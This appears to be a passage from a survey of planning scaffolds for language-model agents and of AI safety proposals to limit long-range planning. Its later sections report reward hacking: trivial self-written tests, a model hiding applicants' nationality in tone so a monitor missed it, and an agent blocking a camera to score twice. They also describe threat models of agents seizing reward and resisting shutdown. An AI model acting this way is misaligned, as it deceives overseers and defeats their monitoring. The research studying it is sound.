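The models in Fan and colleagues' study wrote their own plans. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested a plan written by people, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four other models. The plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and validate the fix. Without the plan, the models solved fewer problems and fell back on procedures they had apparently learned in training. Repeating the plan every five steps made the models follow it more closely and solve more problems, which supports showing a list every turn.

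Models did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Leaving out one of the four phases lowered success even for models that usually skipped that phase. Adding sensible phases, such as running the project's existing tests at the start, could also lower success if they did not match how a model normally worked.

On short tasks, even a general instruction to plan can hurt a weak model. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-criticism. The planning part told the model to divide the task into smaller goals. Averaged over the combinations of the other parts, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on HotpotQA by 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, while tools raised it by 0.177. Planning also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

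These runs had at most four steps of 256 tokens each, so there was little to plan, and a written plan could use up many of the tokens available for solving the problem. A planning aid may therefore help a weak model on a long task it would otherwise abandon, but hinder the same model on a short one.

Unnecessary parts hurt stronger models less. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32% higher with tools alone than with all five parts. The 70B version scored 19% higher with its best combination than with all five, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the difference was less than 1%. But Haiku also gained almost nothing from the four parts other than tools.

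The best form of planning also varies with the model and the task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared several patterns, including searching among candidate plans, dividing a task into levels and fixing the plan in advance. Search worked best for two of the three models on household games and websites, but dividing the task into levels worked best on SWE-bench. Choosing the best pattern for each task in hindsight beat using any one pattern throughout, but three retries with the strongest single pattern removed nearly all of that advantage on the three benchmarks where this was tested.

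### On GAIA, the strongest Claude model gained most

Fan and colleagues' results suggest that planning aids matter less as models improve. Starace (2026) tested a similar prediction in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* and found the opposite among Claude models on harder questions. Five models each attempted 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions three times in each of three scaffolds.

The baseline is a ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a planner without tools writes a short list of next steps, and an actor carries them out. A rater then accepts the answer or rejects it with a reason, and the planner can revise the plan. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the planner writes one detailed plan in advance, and an executor follows it from a fresh prompt. The same model plays every role.

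The Level 2 results below leave out runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

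Opus 4.7, the most capable of the Claude models, gained 28 points from the planner-actor-rater scaffold. On Level 1, its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 3 points, compared with 13 for Sonnet and 25 for Haiku. Starace suggests that a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when questions are hard. Alternatively, the Level 1 questions may have been too easy for the choice of scaffold to make much difference to Opus. Outside the Claude family, Gemini and GPT-5.5 had no clear gain from the planner-actor-rater scaffold.

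On these figures, adding the planner-actor-rater scaffold to Haiku alone closed 79% of its Level 2 gap to Opus. But when both models used the scaffold, Opus's lead grew from 24 points to 33.

It is unclear how much of this was due to planning, because the baseline had different tools. The ReAct agent had to use a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. At Level 2, the ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 and 6 in the planning scaffolds. Better planning could explain the difference, but clicking through web pages also takes more calls than running a search.

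Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, so a separate planning call may have made up for some of the reasoning Opus would normally have done. The gain might be much smaller with extended reasoning switched on.

Missing runs also make the size of the gain uncertain. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all with Claude models. Counting the runs that hit the connection fault as wrong lowers Opus's score with the planner-actor-rater scaffold from 83.7% to 69.8%, and its gain from 28 points to 14. The fault tended to occur after the software had deleted earlier web addresses from a long record, so the excluded runs were probably on harder questions than average, and the higher score may be an overestimate.

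The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, which makes them easier to compare. Opus did about equally well with both. On Level 2, Haiku scored twice as high when it could revise its plan and a rater checked its answers as it did with one fixed plan. On Level 1, Haiku scored 45.9% in ReAct but about 23% with the fixed plan. A weak model may be unable to write a good plan before it has seen any results, or it may need the rater to catch its mistakes. Gemini did best with the fixed plan, so revision and checking don't always help.

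Starace had also predicted that planning in advance would help most with questions that came with documents or spreadsheets. The results did not support this, but there were only 16 such questions. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 questions among them correctly in the ReAct loop.

### Too few steps, or too many

Even a correct plan can be too detailed. In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps in a plan from one to ten on 32 Terminal-Bench tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the plans from the task descriptions, and GLM-5 carried them out. The success rate was highest with six steps. GLM-5 made only one attempt per task and plan, so a single task changed the rate by about three percentage points, and the true peak could easily be at five or seven. GLM-5 was also never run without a plan, so the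 test doesn't show whether a six-step plan was better than no plan.

A simulation in the same study shows why an agent can fail with either too few stages or too many. The simulated agent has to reach a total of 100 in stages, landing within 2 of the target at each stage. One version advances by 5 to 11 per step, usually about 8, and can take at most four steps per stage. With two stages of 50, it always fails, because four steps can't take it past 44. With twenty stages of 5, its first step lands close enough only about 40% of the time, and it has to succeed at all twenty stages. The best number of stages depends on how far the agent moves in one step.

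Wang and colleagues also ask how much of a task a plan should cover before leaving the rest to the model. Each prescribed stage brings its own risk of failure, but it also leaves less for the model to do alone. If a stage succeeds with probability *q*, and adding it raises the model's chance of finishing the rest from *r* to *r*′, the stage is worth adding only when

*q* *r*′ > *r*.

Suppose *q* is 0.95. For a weak model whose chance of finishing would rise from 30% to 35%, the stage raises overall success to about 33%. For a stronger model whose chance would rise from 60% to 62%, it lowers overall success to about 59%. If better models gain less from each additional stage, they should need fewer stages.

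The simulations supported this, and Anthropic's removal of sprints after Opus 4.6 came out is consistent with it. The only direct evidence from a real task is one Terminal-Bench case about scheduling requests to a language model. The agent completed the task when it was given only the first three steps of a plan, but when it was given a full plan, it kept revising intermediate decisions and never reached the final stages.

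Adding instructions can also make a bad plan worse. In another test, a model had to describe charts from their underlying data without seeing the images. When the instructions suited this limited information, about 35% of its answers contained unsupported claims, however many instructions it received. With unsuitable instructions, the rate rose from 20% to nearly 90% as the number of instructions grew. Each rate comes from at most 18 answers, but the rise is too large to be mostly chance.

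### One small model in three roles

A scaffold can also divide work among several calls to a weak model without assigning planning to any of them. *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics card. The tests used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to complete everyday tasks across nine connected apps.

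The same unchanged model acts as agent, summariser and corrector. The summariser shortens the record but keeps details such as login tokens word for word. The corrector checks the agent's code against the apps' documentation. It isn't shown the rest of the run, so that it doesn't adopt the agent's earlier mistakes.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Context window | Tasks | Without the added roles | With the added roles |
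|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 12,000 tokens | All 168 | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Full precision | 12,000 tokens | Easiest level | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| Compressed | 32,000 tokens | All 168 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Compressed | 32,000 tokens | Easiest level | 5.3% | 14.0% |

The scaffold added only six completed tasks overall for the full-precision version and five for the compressed one. The confidence intervals overlap, so these gains could be due to chance. The full-precision version completed no tasks above the easiest level with or without the scaffold. With the scaffold, the model scored slightly higher than a published result for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, but that difference could also be due to chance. The scaffold closed only about 8% of the gap to GPT-4o, which scored 48.8% in the original AppWorld tests.

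In an ablation on the compressed version, the corrector alone raised the score from 3.0% to 4.8%, and the summariser added the rest of the gain. On the hardest tasks, the corrector sometimes invented placeholders for login tokens the agent had obtained earlier, because its isolation kept it from looking them up.

McClendon and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the failures before and after they added the two roles. Failures caused mainly by wrong function arguments fell from 29 to 15, while those caused mainly by reasoning or planning rose from 43 to 54, or from 26% of all failures to 34%. The paper gives identical baseline counts for both versions of the model, so one set is probably mislabeled. McClendon and colleagues attribute the rise to runs that continued until poor planning stopped them, once the model's simpler mistakes were fixed, and not to worse planning.

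## Long tasks planned entirely outside the model

Some scaffolds do all of the planning, so the model only has to carry out steps or translate a request. They work very well when people can describe a task exactly in advance, and one of them completed more than a million steps without an error. They also show that a lot can still go wrong even when a model doesn't have to plan.

### Execution with the plan supplied

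A complete plan doesn't make a long task reliable. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, every prompt named the next number to look up and add, yet the models kept losing track of the total. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, which would not have happened if each step carried the same small risk of error.

Past errors in the record explain part of this decline, but length alone also contributed. When the researchers replaced all of the models' earlier answers with correct ones, the smaller models still did worse on the hundredth turn than on the first.

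Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but they were no better at handling past errors. When the record of earlier turns contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect on the hundredth turn. Within each model family, larger models also kept the total correct for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

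Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. Among models that used reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 added far more. These models date from late 2024 and 2025.

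Sinha and colleagues also tried three fixes that a scaffold could apply. Prompting the models to recheck their previous total had mixed results, because the checks filled the context window and contained mistakes. Taking a majority vote on each turn helped Gemma3 12B only slightly. Keeping just the most recent turns in the prompt helped it much more, since the latest total contains everything required for the next step.

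### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this shortening of the context to its limit. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *D* discs takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 discs. In earlier tests, the best reasoning models of 2025 usually failed beyond five or six discs when they had to write out the whole solution.

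The scaffold, called MAKER, makes a separate model call for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the position of every disc and a two-sentence strategy. Under this strategy, the model moves the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it. Otherwise, the model makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. The model replies with the move and the new positions, which are the only information from the run that the software puts in the next prompt.

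Before accepting a move, the software samples several replies and counts identical ones as votes. It accepts the first answer to lead every other by *k* votes. With *k* = 3, it would accept A after the votes A, A, B, A, A. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or not in exactly the required format, and samples another.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative. The probability that the correct move wins is then

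*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ),

and the probability of completing *n* moves without an error is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 3, the fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/9, and its cube is 1/729. Each move then succeeds about 99.86% of the time, and all 100 moves in a run succeed about 87% of the time. With a single vote per move, all 100 would succeed about three times in 100,000.

| Lead required (*k*) | 100 moves, *p* = 0.9 | 1,048,575 moves, *p* = 0.99 | 1,048,575 moves, *p* = 0.999 |
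|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | 29% | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 87% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which keeps very long tasks practical. This depends on making one move per call. If each call made 100 moves with 99% accuracy per move, only about 37% of the calls would be entirely correct, and the software would need many more samples to find matching replies.

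Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, because they estimated it would be much cheaper than the other proprietary models at this scale. With *k* = 3, it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The software settled the great majority of moves within the first few votes, but one took 18. In that position, the list for one peg ran from disc 14 at the bottom to disc 2 at the top. In some replies, the model mistook disc 14 for the top disc and so chose the wrong move.

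Repeated mistakes like this are the main danger, because voting only removes errors that vary from one reply to the next. Discarding long or malformed replies helped. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the researchers repaired malformed replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves. Dettmers had found that repairing malformed tool requests helped weak coding models. The two results are compatible, because a wrong function name can be a slip in an otherwise sensible reply, whereas a malformed answer to such a simple question often came from confused reasoning.

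People did all the planning in this experiment. They put the strategy in every prompt, made each move one step, and specified what each call would pass to the next. Models suggest this strategy most often when they are given none, so a model could probably have supplied it, but the experiment deliberately excluded that. A short conventional program could also have produced every move. The result shows that a scaffold can make execution almost perfectly reliable, but it doesn't show that a scaffold can find a plan.

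### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

The same method fails on a shorter puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of *n* pieces each swap places on a row by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for *n* = 13. Again the prompt contained the full strategy, each call made one move, and an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted.

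OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with *n* = 11, in 16% with *n* = 12 and in none with *n* = 13. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with *n* = 14, in none with *n* = 15 and in 96% with *n* = 16, so length can't be the reason for the failures. Both models were almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors on those few moves more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of accepting the correct move to about 23%. Since each call starts without any history, later calls can't detect the mistake.

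Their own scaffold, LEAD, gives the model back some of the context. If the votes on a move disagree, the software samples sequences of eight moves, starting from the current position or the one before it, and counts how often each option for the disputed move appears in them. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With LEAD, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with *n* = 13, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in all runs with *n* = 15.

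Different models mostly had difficulty with different moves, so a scaffold could also combine votes from several models. But its designers first have to know that difficult moves exist. Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate in advance for the Towers of Hanoi because they knew every correct move.

### Translation for a conventional planner

A scaffold can also hand planning to a classical planner, a conventional program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. These planners usually read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each requires and the changes it makes. For example, a truck can drive from one city to another only if a road connects them, and afterwards it is in the second city. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and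 the goal.

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 translated an English description of a task into a problem file. The planner Fast Downward then found a plan, and GPT-4 translated it into English. A person had to supply the domain file and one example translation.

Each of the seven domains had 20 problems. The table counts any valid plan, even if it was longer than necessary. GPT-4 also received a worked example when it planned alone.

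| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Rearranging blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

In total, GPT-4 solved 24 of the 140 problems alone and 97 with the planner. Most of the remaining failures came from faulty problem files. In the tile domain, for instance, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the planner could not find a route. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain. In one such attempt, GPT-4 used a term that the domain file did not contain and did not state that one block was on the table.

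The planner therefore replaces the model's planning only if the formal description is correct. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that missing objects, inconsistent terms or missing starting facts can make a problem invalid or unsolvable, and that a planner reliably exposes these faults. A valid description of the wrong problem is harder to catch, because the planner will return a correct plan for that problem.

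Newer models translate much better, at least when the domain file already exists. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) compared six models at translating goals that video-game testers had written informally. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous requests, which a better planner can't resolve.

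Newer models also need the planner less. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models and classical planners on the same 360 new problems, already written in PDDL. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best classical planner. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with random letters, Gemini still solved 231. The models had no tools, and some of their valid plans had more than 200 steps. Classical planners still use far less computation, often only seconds on one processor.

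The benefit of a planning pipeline now varies widely between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested one on PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems. The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6% and also helped GPT-5.4 considerably. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it.

### Outside checks on a model's plans

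LLM+P works only for problems that a planner's formal language can express. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting the model suggest plans and having outside verifiers test them. A separate program can verify each requirement, so the whole problem need not be expressed in one formal language.

The loop begins when the model proposes a plan. If necessary, a model converts the plan into the format that each verifier requires. Some verifiers check firm requirements, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Others, which can be language models, assess softer ones such as style. The software combines the problems they find into a new prompt, and the model tries again until a plan passes every check of a firm requirement. People help clarify the request and build the domain model that the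 verifiers use, but they do not correct individual plans.

With the program VAL as the verifier and up to 15 rounds, the model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in a delivery domain. GPT-4 alone solved about 35% of a set of 600 Blocksworld problems. In a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, the loop solved only about 10%, because the verifier could reject bad plans but the model rarely suggested a good one. Unlike LLM+P, this scaffold leaves much of the planning to the model.

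Kambhampati and colleagues also applied the loop to travel planning, where a trip has to stay within a budget and include varied attractions. The best earlier prompting method with GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded on 0.7% of requests. The loop raised success about sixfold, which would still be only about 4%. Besides suggesting itineraries, the model helped list the checks a plan needed and write code for them.

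Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues later tested the design in four scheduling domains and found substantial gains (*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, 2024). They emphasise that a complete set of sound verifiers guarantees that every plan the system returns is correct. However, the system may not return a plan, and the guarantee covers only the requirements written into the verifiers.

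The proposal's premise that language models cannot plan by themselves is out of date for problems like those in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, but the case for outside verification doesn't depend on it. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and the researchers used VAL to check which of its plans worked.

### What the model still contributes

If ordinary software tracks the state of a task and chooses the actions, the model may have little left to do. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, measured how much the model still contributes in a version of Battleship. The player must find 14 ship squares on an 8-by-8 board with 40 shots and 15 questions, and about one answer in ten is wrong.

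The Battleship agent has four layers. The belief layer keeps 500 possible arrangements of the ships and fires at the square most likely to contain one. The planning layer calculates how much each possible shot or question would narrow down the arrangements. The reflection layer changes the tactics according to fixed rules when the agent's predictions have been poor for several turns. The revision layer replaces those rules with a small language model that chooses how to change the tactics.

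| Agent | Turns with a model call | Games won, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0% | 27 (50.0%) |
| Belief and planning | 0% | 40 (74.1%) |
| With reflection | 0% | 30 (55.6%) |
| With revision by a model | 4.3% | 29 (53.7%) |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 100% | 16 (29.6%) |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 100% | 42 (77.8%) |

Planning added 13 wins without any model calls. The confidence intervals Jung and Son report for the two agents overlap slightly, although they state that the intervals don't overlap. A difference of this size is still unlikely to be chance. The model's revisions had no detectable effect on the number of wins.

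Adding the reflection layer also changed the rules for asking questions, and the agent asked roughly 8 per game instead of 12, so the lower scores with reflection aren't evidence that reflection itself does harm. With the layer installed but its revisions switched off, the agent won 31 games, almost the same number as with them on.

The belief and planning layers together won nearly as many games as GPT-5-mini did alone, whereas Llama 4 Scout alone won none. The layers made up for a weak model by replacing it with human-written rules for updating beliefs and valuing each action. Battleship suits such rules because a program can simulate the board. A model may contribute more by adding options to consider. In the original benchmark, which used different boards, models wrote possible questions as small programs. Llama 4 Scout with that scaffold scored 0.764 for targeting accuracy, while no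 version of Jung and Son's agent exceeded 0.557.

### When the division into steps is the hard part

These scaffolds depend on what people already knew before the run began. MAKER needs the task divided into steps that the model usually gets right, LLM+P needs a correct list of actions and their effects, and the Battleship agent needs a board it can simulate. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that MAKER assumes the boundaries between steps are known in advance. In real work, those boundaries are often irregular, and someone has to discover them.

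Even a small repair can include a step that nobody could have listed at the start. The agent that fixed the shop's sales program learned only from a failed test that the invoice page needed a blank instead of a zero. In a larger project, deciding what to build and which parts depend on one another may be most of the difficulty.

Some tasks fall between these extremes because their order is known but their steps require judgement. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides the tax treatment of a sale into five parts: classification, jurisdiction, rate, exemptions and whether the buyer has to account for the tax. A fixed plan is useful here because the model only has to interpret the sale, which ordinary code would struggle to do, and doesn't have to work out the order of the steps. However, a wrong classification can cause errors in every later part, and a verifier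 that checks only whether the rate fits the classification would miss the original mistake.

A model could instead decide for itself how to split the task. Meyerson and colleagues tried this with multiplication. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers. Other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

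Multiplication is a favourable case because it has one correct answer and well-known ways to split it into steps. Two good plans for a web application may have no steps in common, so software can't choose a plan by counting matching replies. A model would have to judge which plans are equivalent, and it could be wrong too. The most common plan may also be a poor one, and voting on the later steps would only make the system follow that plan more reliably.

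## Holding planning back in training

Some AI safety researchers want developers to deliberately leave long-range planning out of advanced models because they think it would make a system with the wrong goals hard to stop. Leaving it out protects people less than it seems to if a scaffold can supply the planning instead, and gives up much of what people want from agents if a scaffold can't.

### Why long plans cause concern

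In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards for what it does and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that if such a system can plan far ahead much better than people can, and people might one day withhold its reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from control. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to long-term planning agents trained in other ways. They also think tests of a sufficiently capable agent are unlikely to reveal the danger. They therefore propose that the law should forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

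This rule would withhold the whole agent, and so prevent any long project that only such an agent could complete. It would also have to cover more than how developers train a model, or it would miss agents whose planning comes from the software around the model. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, argues for regulating agents by their autonomous action sequences, a standard that could cover a model and its scaffold together.

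Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare training an AI with rewards to training a bear cub with fish. Once grown, the bear can take the fish. An AI that maximises its future reward might likewise seize the mechanism that delivers the reward, and it would then need to stop people from switching it off. Such a plan would bring more reward only over a long period, so a system that looks a short way ahead has little reason to begin it. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon as one possible restraint, along with narrow knowledge, fewer permitted actions and a second system that blocks dangerous actions.

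Their main proposal, called Scientist AI, would withhold goals as well. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it to design experiments. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm. But it would not carry out a project itself, so a person or an agent would have to act on its answers.

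A scaffold could weaken this restraint too. Someone might ask the system which action would best advance a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues anticipate part of the problem, since their measures against agency include avoiding persistent recurrence inside or outside the system. An agent loop is external recurrence because it stores the model's output and feeds it back. Keeping a Scientist AI free of agency would depend on how people run it as well as how they train it.

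### MONA: approval for single steps

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a milder restraint at Google DeepMind. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy whose steps only work together.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* in state *s* that maximises the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA instead maximises

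*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its consequences. The model can still learn to take useful early steps, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful. MONA therefore withholds plans that the overseer doesn't understand, while allowing others.

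In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. MONA used the same feedback but gave the test-writing step no credit for the later success of the code. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.

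In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had hidden nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

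These two experiments had only two steps each. For longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects the box in the hole, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well but could still do so without cheating.

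However, a model trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

The overseer also has to base its approval on judgement rather than results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen model completed the loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned. A good overseer may therefore require a lot of resources, and one that requires few may teach the model little. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the box game with a trained classifier.

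| Training | Blocked the camera to cheat | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best trained classifier | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' data. The last row is Heath's run, which had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath attributes its low score mainly to too little training, so the score doesn't measure how much imperfect approval reduces performance. The run does show that an agent can avoid cheating simply because it has learned to do very little.

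### Training recovery from recent mistakes only

A participant in an online discussion suggested a narrower restraint. An agent's goals form a stack, so that it might edit a line to repair a function and repair the function to finish a program. When the agent gets stuck, it has to step back to a higher-level goal. The worry is that a capable agent might keep stepping back until it reconsiders the goals people gave it.

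One participant suggested measuring how long a model takes to notice a mistake at each level, and training it only on mistakes a few levels up. Developers could plant such mistakes in artificial tasks. They would not train quick recovery from older, higher-level mistakes, which they would treat as a dangerous ability, so the agent would sometimes persist with a hopeless approach until someone restarted it. Another participant objected that this would limit the agent to moderately difficult problems.

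The failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed support the objection, because the original error usually came early in the run. A scaffold could remove much of this handicap by starting a fresh session that compares the work with the original request, which gives the model another chance to catch the mistake. The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness did something similar. Such a check questions the agent's approach but not the user's request, so it might restore the useful part of stepping back without the part that worries people.

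### The case for agents with readable plans

In 2023, some AI safety researchers argued that getting agency from a scaffold is safer than training it into a model. In their view, such an agent consists of parts whose tasks and interfaces people can understand. If a planner passes an executor a subtask in English, a person can read it, change it or stop it. Each step also reflects the model's prediction of what a person would do or approve of, so the agent should avoid subplans people would find unacceptable.

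They added that a scaffold lets a system reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. They considered a weaker model less likely to deceive its developers by pretending to share their aims during training. Improving scaffolds early would also use up the easy gains while models were still weak, making later progress less sudden.

In a related argument, agency has three possible origins. A model can imitate an agent described in its training text, training can select for agency, or a scaffold can supply it explicitly. With a scaffold, overseers can read the system's stated thoughts and rewrite its goals. Proponents of this argument still wanted to train models to be honest and helpful in individual answers. They objected to training models for success at whole projects, and to searching intensively for the scaffold that scored best on a fixed task, because either could produce agency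 that doesn't appear in the system's messages.

The loan experiment shows why those conditions matter. The rewritten application was a plain-English message from one step to the next, much like a handover between two agents. Ordinary training had rewarded the first step for the result of the second, so the message carried a hidden signal, which the monitor missed. People may also read such a message without recognizing its effect on the next step.

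### Developers trained whole tasks anyway

Critics in the same debate replied that developers wouldn't keep to readable parts. They expected reinforcement learning on whole tasks in complicated environments to be the fastest route to capable agents, and this would move the planning inside the model. They also pointed out that Auto-GPT didn't work, and that dividing up a task rarely beat a good prompt. One supporter answered that written reasoning, simple division of tasks and human-style use of tools already mattered, and guessed that training on whole tasks end to end would add little.

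The critics were closer to the truth about training. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI described its reasoning model o1, cites reports that reinforcement learning was a key part of o1. The author had hoped that developers would keep to language modelling, but did not object to larger systems that called such models many times. Later models needed less scaffolding. Opus 4.5 did as well in METR's plain loop as in Claude Code, and Anthropic dropped the sprints from its scaffold after Opus 4.6 came out.

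The supporters were right that written reasoning would remain important. Coding agents still reason in words, keep to-do lists and write handover notes that people can read. But one critic predicted that this written reasoning would become less faithful as models improved, because more of the thinking would happen inside the model.

### Abilities that a scaffold could release

An overhang is a stock of unused ability that a small further advance could release. *The Agency Overhang*, written after the release of GPT-4, warns about models that perform short mental tasks well but can't carry out long plans. New training or a better scaffold might supply the missing ability within weeks or months, so testing such a model without a scaffold would not show that it was safe. Anyone with access to the model could work on scaffolds, since this takes little computing power, and a model good at programming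 might improve its own scaffold. The essay recommends that developers stop training more powerful models and study agents built from weaker ones.

*LLMs as a Planning Overhang* treats language models as increasingly good planners that lack goals of their own. If someone later builds an agent that pursues goals, the agent could use these models for plans and forecasts, and so become dangerous sooner. The paper considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down planning tools, so that the first goal-directed agents have less help. *The Agency Overhang*, by contrast, opposes any rush to build agents.

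The evidence so far is mixed on whether a scaffold can suddenly make a model much more capable. METR's improved scaffold helped GPT-4 much less than OpenAI's further training had, but switching to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score by 36 points. Even if scaffolds rarely make a large difference, a safety test that uses one poor scaffold can badly underestimate what a model can do.

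### Would a scaffold undo the restraint?

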